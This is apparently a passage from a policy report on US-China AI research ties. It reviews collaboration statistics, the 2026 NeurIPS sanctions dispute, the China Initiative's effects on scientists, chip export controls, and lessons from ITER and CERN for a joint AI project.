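Since 2008, researchers in the United States and China have written more AI papers together, and cited each other more, than those in any other pair of countries. Joint papers and citations between the two countries have both risen steadily since the 1990s. But the numbers expected by chance have risen faster, so from 2000 to 2021 the actual numbers fell further below them.

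This drift was under way in the 2000s, so neither the China Initiative nor the chip controls can have started it. The US Justice Department began the initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, in 2018. The chip controls date from October 2022, after the AI papers in this study end. Either policy may have made the drift worse.

The size of the two countries' AI research may explain part of the gap. Gallo and colleagues find that the countries with the most AI papers are mostly drifting apart. So are the largest European producers, even though France and Germany aren't in a technology war. A big country can find most of the specialists it needs at home, and its foreign partners may more often be smaller countries that want access to its labs. If so, some distance between the United States and China would have appeared as Chinese research grew, even if their governments had been friendly.

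The two countries also differ in whom they work with. Gallo and colleagues call a partnership significant if its score averaged more than 2 from 2017 to 2021, well above what chance would produce. The United States had 46 significant partners across South America, Europe, Africa and Asia. China had about as many joint papers in total but only 17 significant partners, mostly neighbours or countries with old ties to it, such as Pakistan and Vietnam. Hong Kong, counted separately in the data, was also one of the 17. The United States and China were not significant partners of each other.

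### Where India and the European countries stand

Gallo and colleagues also tracked how the 30 countries with the most AI papers moved in relation to the United States and China. They grouped the countries by whether their scores for joint papers and citations rose or fell together.

| Change in research ties, 2000–2021 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Closer to the United States, further from China | Britain, Germany |
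| Closer to both | France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan, Israel |
| Closer to China, no clear change with the United States | Spain, Australia, Brazil, Russia |
| Closer to China, further from the United States | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |

Some of these placements are uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, Gallo and colleagues list Spain and Australia among the countries that moved closer to both powers. Australia also moves closer to both when they correct for the extra variation. Countries in the same group also moved at different speeds. Japan drew closer to China faster than to the United States, while France did the opposite.

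The table shows how much ties changed rather than how close they were, a distinction that matters most for India. Its ties with the United States weakened dramatically, but they had been so strong that the two countries were still significant partners in 2017–2021. An American lab that wanted Indian colleagues would have found plenty of existing contacts. Gallo and colleagues suggest that India, whose international papers and citations are growing quickly, may be becoming a third centre of AI research. That is possible, but it would not necessarily mean that India is also drawing closer to China.

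These movements do not closely follow military and political alliances. Belfield's proposed partnership of American allies would include South Korea and Taiwan, which were moving towards China in research and away from the United States. Canada and Japan, which MacAskill wants as founders of Intelsat for AGI, were moving towards both China and the United States.

EU members appear in all four groups, so the EU has no single position between the two powers. Its members also don't collaborate especially closely with one another. Germany, France and Italy each work with smaller neighbours more than chance predicts, but no more than chance predicts with each other. Together the EU countries and Britain have more international collaborations than either the United States or China, but Gallo and colleagues describe a set of hubs with spokes, in which the hubs are poorly connected to each other.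 A European lab like the one Juijn and colleagues propose would have to build many of those connections itself.

Gallo and colleagues think the EU is well placed to act as a bridge between the United States and China. France, Italy and the Netherlands could plausibly do this, but it would be harder for Germany, the EU's largest producer of AI papers, which was moving away from China.

### The turn in 2019

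Kitajima and Okamura (2023), in *Evolving landscape of US-China science collaboration*, date the split much later. They also used OpenAlex, but they covered all sciences and measured joint papers as a share of the two countries' combined output. That share rose rapidly after 2000, especially in the early 2010s. In 2019 it began to fall in most natural sciences, which here include computer science.

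The two studies are compatible. Until 2019, joint papers were rising as a share of combined output, but more slowly than would be expected by chance, so collaboration relative to chance was already falling. In 2019 the share began to fall too.

Kitajima and Okamura compared the United States, China, the EU, Britain and Japan, and found a reversal only between the United States and China. The pandemic affected all five, so it can't be the whole explanation. They also followed the affiliations of up to 199 of the most productive researchers in each field from year to year. In the natural sciences, moves from China to the United States and moves in the other direction each grew from under 20% of all moves among the five in 2001 to over 30% by 2018. After that, moves from China to the United States fell, while moves in the other direction fluctuated. The data end in 2021, so they cover only a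 short time after the reversal.

Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from another database, Web of Science, and found that the US-Chinese partnership in AI also peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). Zhang sees research networks forming two clusters, one around each country.

Part of the decline may reflect changes in how researchers list their affiliations. Kitajima and Okamura cite an analysis by Van Noorden, which found that the number of scholars listing affiliations in both countries fell by more than 20% after 2019. A single author with posts in Beijing and Boston can make a paper count as joint. If that author drops one affiliation to avoid suspicion, the number of joint papers falls even if no collaboration has ended.

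### Evidence from the main conferences

AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, and studies of conference papers are more up to date. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and mid-2024. In 2020–2024 the United States and China still collaborated more than any other pair of countries, accounting for about 12.4% of all international collaboration. Their share was highest, at about 15%, in research on the web and information retrieval, where China is strong.

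In machine learning, whose methods underlie frontier models, the figure was only about 8%, and American researchers worked more with Britain and with Germany than with China. Li and colleagues base this on three conferences: ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems).

International work of every kind also fell sharply in machine learning. Li and colleagues measured it by counting how many of the possible pairs of authors on a paper were in different countries. That would be four of six pairs (67%) for a paper with two authors in each of two countries, and seven of 28 (25%) for a paper with seven authors in one country and one abroad. In machine learning, 5% of pairs crossed a border in 2020–2024, less than in any of the other four fields.

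In most of the five fields, the share of papers with authors in more than one country rose over the long run, reaching 40% in computer vision. But the share of cross-border pairs mostly peaked in 2010–2014 and then declined. The two measures can move in opposite directions because teams have grown, and a foreign co-author may now be one of eight people rather than one of two.

Li and colleagues speculate that worsening relations between the United States and China caused the fall in machine learning, but missing data may explain part of it. They took authors' countries and employers from OpenAlex, which lacks affiliations for some important papers, including the one that introduced PyTorch, a widely used software library. Without an affiliation, an author can't be identified as working abroad or for a company. The measured share of machine-learning papers with an author from industry fell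 to 11% in the same years, which seems too low for conferences such as NeurIPS, where Google was the top contributor until 2025. The 8% figure is probably more reliable than the 5% figure because it compares only the collaborations that the database recorded.

Li and colleagues also cite Stanford's 2023 AI Index. It reports that the number of joint US-Chinese AI publications roughly quadrupled from 2010 to 2021, but grew by only 2.1% in 2021, the smallest annual increase of the period.

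None of these studies counts AI safety papers separately, so they can't show whether cooperation has held up better in the parts of safety research that Bucknall and colleagues consider suitable for rivals to work on together. They also miss most work inside frontier companies, which publish only some of what they learn, so frequent co-authorship between American and Chinese universities wouldn't show whether companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek cooperate.

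China's growth will probably keep pushing down the shares of joint papers, whatever happens to their number. Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) examined all accepted NeurIPS papers and found that China became the largest contributor in 2025 and was growing faster than anywhere else. Tsinghua University in Beijing replaced Google as the top institution. The New York-based Association for Computing Machinery told The Wire China that authors in China led 40% of the 40,000 articles it published in 2025, double the share in 2020. Chinese researchers now depend less on American partners to do or publish good work.

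Researchers in the United States describe a more abrupt split. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, has seen "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries and says people worry even about giving a talk at a Chinese university. Given the counts, collaborations can't be that rare across the field as a whole, but they may well be among the people around Ren. A professor at a leading public university told The Wire China that it had become very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. If fewer Chinese students come to American universities now, fewer researchers will have former classmates in both countries in ten years, and joint papers often depend on such ties.

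### The NeurIPS dispute of March 2026

NeurIPS is the largest of the three big machine-learning conferences, and a foundation in California runs it. Its handbook for the 2026 meeting, published on 23 March, barred the conference from reviewing or publishing papers from institutions under American sanctions and linked to a US government database of them. NeurIPS had excluded some sanctioned institutions before, but the database covered many more. It included dozens of Chinese organisations, among them the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. The rule also put at risk papers that researchers elsewhere wrote with people at these institutions.

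Within days, some senior Chinese researchers resigned from their roles at the conference, and the China Computer Federation urged its members to disengage unless the rule changed, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's main federation of scientists and engineers, condemned the rule as an attack on the independence of research. Yicai Global's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* quotes CAST's "firm determination" to build a shared future for mankind and reports its confidence that China will become self-reliant in advanced technology.

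On 27 March CAST turned the protest into a boycott. According to its *Statement* (2026), it stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026 and redirected the money to Chinese conferences, or to foreign ones that respect Chinese scholars' rights. It would also no longer count papers accepted by NeurIPS 2026 as representative achievements when researchers applied for its project funding.

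NeurIPS withdrew the rule the same day, four days after publishing it. NeurIPS (2026) said that a misunderstanding between the foundation and its lawyers had led the handbook to link to a tool covering "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than the law required. It apologised, replaced the link and said that its policy had not changed from earlier years. According to The Wire China, the restriction it had meant to apply concerns a list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups.

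Baptista, who covered the dispute for Reuters, noted that the reversal came soon after the boycott. Pressure from China may have led the foundation to check its rule sooner, but the foundation's explanation is believable. It had little to gain from banning researchers it was free to admit, in a year when China was its largest source of papers.

CAST kept its boycott in place after the apology. The boycott concerns only money from CAST, so it is narrower than some accounts suggest, and CAST still accepts that NeurIPS papers have academic influence if Chinese scientific societies evaluate them fairly. Its informal effect may have been larger. A Chinese scientist who had helped run paper selection at NeurIPS told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit papers for fear it would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. Another scientist had not decided whether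 to submit a few weeks before the May deadline, partly because the co-authors worked in different regions and companies and had different priorities.

The dispute also strengthened the case in China for separate institutions, because it showed that a mistake in a California foundation's handbook could shut Chinese researchers out of the field's main meeting, even if only for four days. In the following weeks, CAST and other national bodies asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make those meetings more competitive. Lijun Wu, a Chinese researcher on the NeurIPS organising committee, wrote that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others".

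The 2026 NeurIPS conference takes place in Sydney from 6 to 12 December, with smaller sites in Atlanta and Paris. *NeurIPS 2026* (Sokolov and Kogan, 2026) reports that it accepted 7,896 papers for its main track, compared with 6,352 at ICML and 5,355 at ICLR, and expects about 35,000 people. These totals aren't broken down by country, so Chinese submissions could have fallen sharply while the conference stayed the largest of the three. Some Chinese institutions did stay involved, since the organising committee listed by NeurIPS includes one researcher from Peking University and one from Ant Group, a Chinese technology company.

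## What the restrictions have done to research and to China's progress

Chinese scientists turned away from NeurIPS within days of its rule on sanctioned institutions, so the cause is clear. The wider fall in US-Chinese collaboration is harder to explain. It began around 2019, as American investigations of scientists spread, but Chinese research was also maturing, and the pandemic soon closed borders. The most useful evidence comes from studies that compare scientists affected by a restriction with similar scientists who weren't. Most of these studies cover medicine or many sciences at once, and none gives a separate result for AI.

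### The China Initiative

The US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin et al., 2022) reports that it mostly pursued university scientists of Chinese origin over "research integrity", mainly for not telling American funders about their ties to Chinese institutions. Officials openly investigated about 150 academics and brought criminal charges against two dozen. Chemistry World reports that many of the criminal cases were dismissed. After agents arrested MIT engineer Gang Chen in January 2021, Chen's lab closed and the research group dispersed. Prosecutors dropped all charges a year later. The department formally ended the Initiative in February 2022.

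An overlapping campaign began in August 2018, when the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, started asking universities about foreign support that their scientists had not disclosed. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, count at least 214 scientists under investigation by July 2021, about 90% of them over links to China. The two campaigns began three months apart, so researchers can't easily separate their effects. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Isolation*, treat all the restrictions of 2018 as a single event.

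Many more scientists changed their behaviour than were investigated. Aghion and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of 1,949 researchers at leading American universities. Of the American scientists who had recently done research involving China, 16% had ended or suspended a collaboration early. They most often did so because the Initiative made them want to distance themselves from Chinese partners.

### How the affected scientists fared

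Three studies estimate the restrictions' effects using a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose scientists with American partners received 100 citations a year before 2018 and 110 afterwards, while similar scientists with European partners went from 100 to 117. The first group gained 7 fewer citations than the second, and the method treats that difference as the effect of the restrictions. This works only if both groups would have gained the same number of citations without the restrictions.

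Aghion and colleagues apply the method to researchers in China, and Jia and colleagues to life scientists in the United States. In *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) follow American scientists and engineers to see whether they lost funding or changed topics.

| Study | Affected scientists | Comparison group | Change relative to the comparison group | Fields |
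|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aghion and colleagues | 23,662 in China who relied on American co-authors | 17,858 in China who relied on European co-authors | Citations down 6%, papers in top journals down 9%, all papers down about 1% | 16 fields, including computer science |
| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 in the US with Chinese co-authors | 78,086 in the US with other foreign co-authors | Citations down about 10%, papers down 2% | Life sciences |
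| Li, Ma and colleagues | 6,926 in the US with at least three papers with Chinese co-authors | 13,685 similar scientists with other foreign co-authors | Federal funding down 17.5%, larger changes of topic | Science and engineering, including computing |

The researchers in China found as many new co-authors as before, because they replaced Americans with people from other countries. But their co-authors now had weaker publication records on average, and the researchers' own work suffered. Aghion and colleagues estimate that when a team of four lost one American, the loss was about one whole paper rather than a quarter of one. This is roughly what would happen if each American had been essential to the paper.

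Researchers in the most-cited third lost the most, about 16 of their 118 citations a year, or 13%, while those in the middle third lost about 6%. Researchers whose American partners had usually been the senior authors published 23% fewer papers in top journals, but those whose American partners had played supporting roles saw little change. This comparison excludes computer science, where authors often list their names alphabetically.

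The effect on China as a whole is much less certain. The researchers in the sample lost papers equal to about 1% of China's yearly output in top journals. That figure leaves out most of the other people affected, so Aghion and colleagues make a rough national estimate. The American share of authorship on China's top-journal papers fell from 12% in 2017 to 7% in 2021. If output fell by 4% for each point lost, as it did in the sample, China published about 20% fewer such papers than it would have done. This estimate assumes that the restrictions caused the whole fall in the American share, and that losing an American partner hurt other researchers as much as it hurt those who relied on Americans most. The European share held steady over the same years, which supports the first assumption, but there is little evidence for the second. Aghion and colleagues also acknowledge a study with a similar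 design that found a much smaller effect. Whatever the size of the effect, China's output in top journals kept rising.

The pandemic disrupted work with Europe too, and Jia and colleagues see the gap open in 2019, before it began.

Li, Ma and colleagues found that scientists with Chinese co-authors changed topics more than the comparison group after 2018. They measured the change by comparing the mix of journals each scientist cited with the mix he or she had cited earlier. Scientists who kept to their old topics lost a significant amount of federal funding relative to the comparison group, but those who changed topics most did not.

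Changing topics may not be what protected scientists' funding. Scientists chose whether to change, and those with good connections may have found it easier both to switch and to win grants. In the most sensitive fields, such as nanotechnology and sensors, changing topics was associated with larger funding losses. It also gave no clear protection to scientists of Asian descent or to those early in their careers.

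By the end of 2021, 92% of the scientists with Chinese co-authors were still publishing, compared with 95% of the others. Some of those who stopped may have joined companies that publish little, as AI researchers often do. The funding data also cover industry poorly, so an AI professor who swapped a federal grant for money from Google could appear to have lost the grant without replacing it.

Which country lost more depends on how one counts. Aghion and colleagues split credit for each paper among its authors and find China more exposed, because joint papers tend to have more Chinese authors than American ones. CSET's *Research Impact, Research Output, and the Role of International Collaboration* removes joint papers from the count and finds that China's partners lose proportionally more output than China does. This calculation doesn't predict how much output would actually fall, since scientists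 who lose a partner usually write something else.

### Fear and departures

Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities. They found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country, though 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% now wanted to avoid applying for them, which may explain part of the funding loss that Li, Ma and colleagues found. Engineers and computer scientists were especially likely to avoid grant applications, so AI research is probably affected too.

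The percentages are probably too high. The sample was not random, and Xie and colleagues ran the survey for an organisation that Asian American scholars founded in response to Chen's case. They warn that the likely biases would exaggerate the harm. Respondents also blamed anti-Asian hatred and violence (65%) almost as often as government investigations (67%), and ending the investigations would do nothing about the violence.

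Evidence on departures depends less on opinion but has no comparison group. Xie and colleagues used the affiliations on 2.3 million papers to count scientists of Chinese origin who moved from the United States to China. By 2018, three to five times as many were returning each year as in 2005–2010. By 2021, it was five to six times as many, except in the life sciences. Most of the rise therefore came before the Initiative could have had much effect. Chinese universities were offering money, status and capable colleagues throughout this period.

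Stanford SCCEI, a research centre on China's economy, reports from the published version of the study that total departures rose by 75% after the Initiative began, and that two thirds of those who left went to China, up from 48% in 2010. The Initiative may well have accelerated the trend, but measuring by how much would require a comparison with another group, such as Indian scientists in the United States.

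Song-Chun Zhu, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, was one of those who returned. He became head of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. An article that circulated widely on Chinese social media thanked Donald Trump for sending such people home. But most scientists of Chinese origin stayed in the United States.

### Are joint AI papers better?

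The best-known finding about AI itself comes from AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2024), in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*. In *The global geography of artificial intelligence in life science research*, which covers almost 400,000 papers, Schmallenbach, Bärnighausen and Lerchenmueller similarly found that international teams of all kinds had more influence than teams from one country.

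But good scientists may be more likely to collaborate with foreign colleagues. Among the life scientists studied by Jia and colleagues, those with Chinese co-authors received an average of 384 citations a year before the investigations began to have an effect, while those with other foreign co-authors received 114. The first group also published about twice as many papers. When the investigations disrupted their work with China, their citations fell by about 10% relative to the second group. The fall would probably have been larger if Chinese partners had been responsible for most of the original gap in citations, although the investigations ended only some of the joint work.

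Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing joint papers with other papers whose authors have equally good records, but they still can't see which ideas looked most promising at the start. A researcher with two ideas may save the better one for work with a famous colleague overseas.

Joint papers can also gain citations without being better research, because they have readers in both countries from the start. Aghion and colleagues cite a study showing that American scientists cite Chinese papers less than expected, while Chinese scientists cite them more.

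Some of the apparent benefit of collaboration is probably real, because Chinese researchers did worse after losing American partners, even when they found others. This is better evidence than a comparison of papers, but it covers many sciences together, and the size of the benefit in AI is unknown. AI may differ from chemistry or physics because AI researchers can download one another's code and models without working together.

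### Security rules and sensitive fields

*The Securitization of Science* (Wagner, 2026) found that China's international research collaboration fell more in less sensitive fields than in sensitive ones, although research-security rules are meant to reduce collaboration only where it is dangerous. Wagner examined China's publications from 2018 onwards and sorted fields by how easily their results could have military as well as civilian uses. The share of papers with foreign co-authors fell in every field, by 3 to 6 percentage points in sensitive fields such as computer science, engineering and physics, and by 8 to 24 points in fields such as psychology, nursing and dentistry.

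Wagner concludes that security rules mostly end collaborations of little value to the scientists involved. Researchers at the frontier have more to lose, so they put up with the paperwork and the risk. This is plausible, but the data don't establish it, and Wagner says the data can't show the effects of any particular policy.

By Wagner's figures, China's international papers rose from about 140,000 in 2018 to about 230,000 in 2025, but its purely domestic papers rose faster, from 464,000 to 1.08 million. Fields are also hard to compare in percentage points, because a fall from 40% to 32% looks much larger than a fall from 15% to 12%, although both cut a field's share by a fifth.

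The more serious problem is that Wagner counts partners from every country, while the strictest rules are American. If a computer scientist in Beijing replaces a colleague in Boston with one in Berlin, the American rule has worked as intended but the international share stays the same. Aghion and colleagues found that Chinese researchers did replace Americans with people from other countries. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, by the Australian think tank ASPI, specifically covers US-Chinese collaboration in critical technologies. It reports that this collaboration peaked in 2019 and concludes that security policies are having an effect. The timing fits, but China's own growth or the pandemic could also explain the decline.

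Chinese policy was changing too. The Quincy Institute says that China's Five-Year Plan for 2016–20 included a separate programme for international science, but the next two plans did not. The institute cautions against taking this to mean that China had lost interest in cooperation.

Wagner also looked for signs that researchers were disguising sensitive work. In computer science papers with Chinese authors, the word "cryptography" became 63% less frequent between 2014–2017 and 2019–2023, compared with 6% less frequent in the field worldwide. "Jamming" became half as frequent in the Chinese papers but nearly five times as frequent worldwide. However, "drone" became about seven times as frequent in the Chinese papers, a much larger increase than in the rest of the world, and researchers trying to avoid attention would be unlikely to keep using that word. Each sample contains only a few thousand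 papers, and researchers seem at least as likely to have changed what they study as how they describe it.

None of this evidence measures leaks of unpublished knowledge to the Chinese military. The rules are meant to stop those leaks, and they could succeed or fail at that whether or not they reduce the number of joint papers. The China Initiative's record on this is not encouraging, since Aghion and colleagues note that only a small share of its cases included charges of economic espionage.

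### Chinese patents and American science

Restrictions on scientific exchange can slow China only if China still needs American science. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (Chen and Esposito, 2026) tested whether it does by translating the abstracts of 6.7 million Chinese patents and searching earlier scientific papers for the same technical phrases. Credit for each phrase was divided among the countries whose papers contained it.

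In 2000, Chinese papers accounted for 1% of these links and American papers for 32%. By 2025, China's share was 26% and the American share 17%. China was also ahead in AI and semiconductors, while the United States kept a small lead in biotechnology, quantum technology and high-performance computing.

Chen and Esposito also traced each phrase to the country where it first appeared. Of the phrases more than ten years old, 41% began in the United States and 3% in China. Of the newer phrases, 46% began in China and 12% in the United States. Chinese inventors therefore still build on a great deal of old American work, which restrictions cannot take back.

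The method shows where knowledge is available, which may differ from where inventors got it. If Chinese scientists publish twice as many papers about a technique that Americans invented, China's share rises even if every Chinese inventor still reads the American papers. Chen and Esposito also assign each paper to the country of its last author, so some of what they call self-reliance may be collaboration. For example, a project led from Beijing with colleagues in California counts as Chinese.

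According to *Has China caught up to the US in AI research* (2023), Chinese authors wrote more than 70% of China's AI papers without foreign partners, and fewer than 12% had American co-authors. Ending all joint work between the two countries would directly affect only that share, though it probably includes some of China's best papers.

### Open models and chip limits

Export controls on chips might have had unintended effects. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) argues that they pushed Chinese developers towards open models, which foreign governments can't switch off.

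Jin and colleagues studied forks on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A fork is a copy of a project that a user makes to use or change it. The researchers compared the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022 and the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Chinese forks of projects related to language models rose by an average of 143 a week per 1,000 projects, and American forks by 12. The researchers also looked at projects unrelated to language models, to allow for general changes in how much people were programming.

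The weak point is that they identify Chinese programmers by the time of day. They assign a fork to China if it happens in the first 18 hours of the day, and to the United States if it happens in the last six. If the times are in Universal Time, as GitHub's public records are, the "Chinese" hours include the working day in India and most of Europe, as well as the morning in New York. Other news may also have affected the results. DeepSeek released its V3 model just over three weeks after the last of the four events, and that would have led programmers to copy code whatever the US government had done.

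Jin and colleagues also find more Chinese research on ways to save compute, such as shrinking models or running them on phones. But they compare numbers of papers rather than shares of Chinese AI research, so the field's overall growth in China could explain the result. The claim that scarcity encouraged efficiency is more convincing in particular cases. DeepSeek, for example, built V3 and its successor R1 with Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market to comply with the controls.

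A country that learns to do more with fewer chips may still progress more slowly than it would have with plenty. Some evidence suggests that chip limits do constrain Chinese companies. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers have brought the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of H100s into China, which they would not have done if Chinese companies could easily get enough chips at home. In November 2026 The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cited unnamed sources as saying that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. This forecast is specific, but it assumes a complete loss of access and comes from people who may want looser rules.

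A rough calculation also suggests that compute matters. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, and China's compute doubles every nine months, China would need almost a year to match what American developers can do today. Epoch AI measures an average lag of seven months. A shortage of chips could therefore account for the whole lag, and distillation, rented chips and efficient methods could explain why it is shorter than this calculation implies. The calculation is rough because no developer puts a whole country's chips into one model.

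Even if the shortage explains the lag, the controls caused only part of the shortage. American companies have also spent far more on data centres, and would probably have been ahead without the controls. Epoch AI's seven-month average can't be used to compare the lag before and after the controls, because it begins in 2023 and the main controls date from October 2022. The controls very likely slow China, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

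### From the harm of separation to the case for pooling

The damage to scientists is a good argument for ending unjustified investigations and letting researchers choose their partners, but governments can do both without building anything together.

A joint lab is also unlikely to reproduce the benefits of ordinary collaboration. In most of the collaborations in these studies, scientists chose their own partners and published the results. OpenSeek would merge two companies by government decision and keep much of its work secret. Chinese researchers who lost American partners found new ones quickly, but their work still suffered. This suggests that the particular partner matters a great deal, and governments are unlikely to choose partners as well as the scientists did.

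The lab would also have to recruit people the restrictions had frightened. Many of the scientists best able to work between the two countries are Chinese-born researchers in the United States, and 65% of those Xie and colleagues surveyed worried about collaborating with China. Recruits would have to trust that a later administration would not treat their work at the lab as evidence against them, and Chen's case gives them reason to hesitate.

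If joint AI research is more influential, pooling might also speed up AI development. For people who support pooling to slow it down, AlShebli and colleagues' result is welcome only if the joint work is about safety or the partners use their better methods to gain time.

Chen and Esposito argue instead for continued collaboration because separate development leaves each country with fewer chances to see what the other is building. They don't test this claim, and joint papers would reveal little about a secret national project.

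The evidence on China's progress matters mainly for judging what each side could offer in a negotiation. If China needs little new American science, it has little reason to join a project that shares only research. It would want chips, which are much harder for the United States to share.

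## What earlier joint science projects show

The United States, China, the European Union and India already work together on ITER, a large experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Japan, South Korea and Russia are also members. People who propose joint AI development cite CERN more often, but ITER's membership is much closer to what they want.

### ITER

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor, which would make energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. It should produce 500 megawatts of heat from 50 megawatts of heating power, but no electricity. The project grew out of a 1985 summit at which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to promote fusion research together. The United States left in the late 1990s and returned in 2003. China and South Korea also joined in 2003, and India joined in 2005. The seven members signed a founding agreement in 2006.

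ITER's members provide nine tenths of their contributions to construction as finished parts and buildings instead of money. Europe is responsible for 45.6% of construction and the other members for 9.1% each. According to ITER's *FAQs*, the members divide the work through about 140 arrangements, each of which sets the value of a part in a special currency worth about €2,132 a unit in 2025. If they value a magnet at 10,000 units, or about €21 million, the country that delivers it gets credit for 10,000 units whether it cost €15 million or €40 million to make.

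A joint AI project could keep its accounts the way ITER does, with the H100 chip as its unit. But ITER's members make the parts themselves so that each learns how to build a fusion reactor, whereas the United States is trying to keep China from learning how to make advanced chips.

Under the 2006 ITER agreement, which accompanies the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), a member that invents something while working on ITER must license it free of charge to the other members for publicly funded fusion research. For commercial fusion, it must offer them terms at least as good as those it gives anyone else. The licences remain valid even if a member leaves. *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property* (Takano, 2016) describes the shared database in which members declare their inventions.

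ITER may use a supplier's pre-existing trade secrets to build, run and repair the machine, but must keep them confidential. Other members can only ask to buy a licence or the finished part. The title of US ITER's *~9% for 100% of ITER technology and science* is therefore a slight exaggeration. This exception for trade secrets would matter far more for AI, because much of what a frontier lab knows is a trade secret. Under ITER's rules, OpenAI and DeepSeek could join a project and keep most of their methods from each other.

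The agreement also lets members withhold anything that their export-control laws forbid them to transfer. An AI project with the same clause could let the United States withhold its best chips.

ITER is very late and far over budget. Feore (2026), in *Brussels bets on fusion power*, reports that it was originally expected to cost €5.9 billion and start in 2016. EU auditors now put Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion. No meaningful total exists, because the members pay their own factories in their own currencies. ITER now plans to start research in 2034 and to run on deuterium and tritium, the fuel for a power plant, from 2039 (American Nuclear Society, *ITER begins operations at its magnet cold test facility*). Work has gone better under this plan. In July 2026 engineers installed the sixth of nine sections of the reactor's core almost six months early, according to World Nuclear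 News' *In pictures* (2026).

ITER's delays may extend the project beyond the latest date its treaty allows. Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER* reports that the members have moved the end of the project from 2042 to 2059. The agreement took effect in 2007 for 35 years, and the members may extend it by at most ten years, to 2052. Running to 2059 would apparently require an amendment that all seven members ratify.

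Shared construction caused some of these problems. ITER acknowledges that dividing manufacturing among its members made the project considerably more complex, and that growing from four members to seven raised costs because more parts from different makers had to fit together. But a single country would also have struggled with a machine that nobody had built before. In a presentation, Becoulet blames late deliveries, poor quality, trouble with the regulator, the pandemic and unrealistic plans. Nuclear Engineering International adds that starting in 2025, as once planned, would have meant running a machine with known defects.

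Chatham House, a British think tank, points out that a "CERN for AI" could avoid much of this, since a data centre consists of thousands of identical chips that builders can add in stages. Slow decisions would be harder to avoid. ITER's members must agree unanimously on the total budget, how to share costs and whom to admit. A fusion experiment can survive years of argument over such questions, but a joint lab with a seven-month lead over its competitors would lose that lead.

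ITER also never had to stay ahead of other fusion projects, whereas OpenSeek would fail at its main purpose if a member overtook it. ITER's members openly run their own fusion programmes, and China set up a consortium in 2024 to build an industrial prototype. Private fusion companies raised a record $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (nuclear-news, 2026). When the European Commission published plans for commercial fusion in December 2026, its research commissioner said, "We are here to win a global technology race." ITER's members want experimental results from it, and those remain useful even if a competitor builds a power plant first.

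Military value has shaped which fusion research countries share. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union kept their work on magnetic fusion, the method ITER uses, secret until the late 1950s, when it had become clear that the problem was very hard and military benefits were unlikely. Laser fusion, which ITER says was developed mainly to simulate nuclear explosions, has remained largely within national programs.

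Political crises have not broken ITER up. Russia is still a member despite its invasion of Ukraine and the EU's sanctions, and Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes the EU's continued reliance on Russian expertise and technology as a dilemma. In June 2026 the members resolved to keep working together, according to ITER (2026). Contributions in kind help explain why the project has held together, because expelling a member could leave the reactor without a part that only that member was making. Chips would not bind partners in the same way, because if one country withdrew its share, the others could buy more.

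### CERN

Twelve European states founded CERN, the particle-physics laboratory, in 1954. Its convention rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results public. Governments kept their nuclear weapons research at home. Each member has one vote on the council, so a large country cannot control the council by paying more.

*Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (Frazier, 2024) points out that CERN's founders were close neighbours with similar aims, not rivals. The Soviet bloc set up its own laboratory at Dubna two years after CERN's founding. But in 1967 CERN agreed to supply equipment for a Soviet accelerator at Serpukhov, soon to be the most powerful in the world, and in return its physicists could do experiments there. Russia later became an observer at CERN, which suspended that status in March 2022 and ended most of its cooperation with Russia in 2024. Unlike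 ITER, CERN did not depend on Russia to finish its main machine.

CERN's members had a strong reason to share costs. The United States tried to build a larger collider alone, but Congress cancelled it in 1993 after spending about $2 billion. Frazier suggests that some members of Congress objected because CERN was planning a similar machine for about an eighth of the price. The case for sharing costs is much weaker for AI, at least in the United States, where several companies can pay for frontier models themselves. It is stronger for Europe and India.

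Frazier concludes that a "CERN for AI" probably wouldn't work and prefers a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose experts periodically review the latest research. Such a panel would need no chips and could include both China and the United States, but it would not pool any research or resources.

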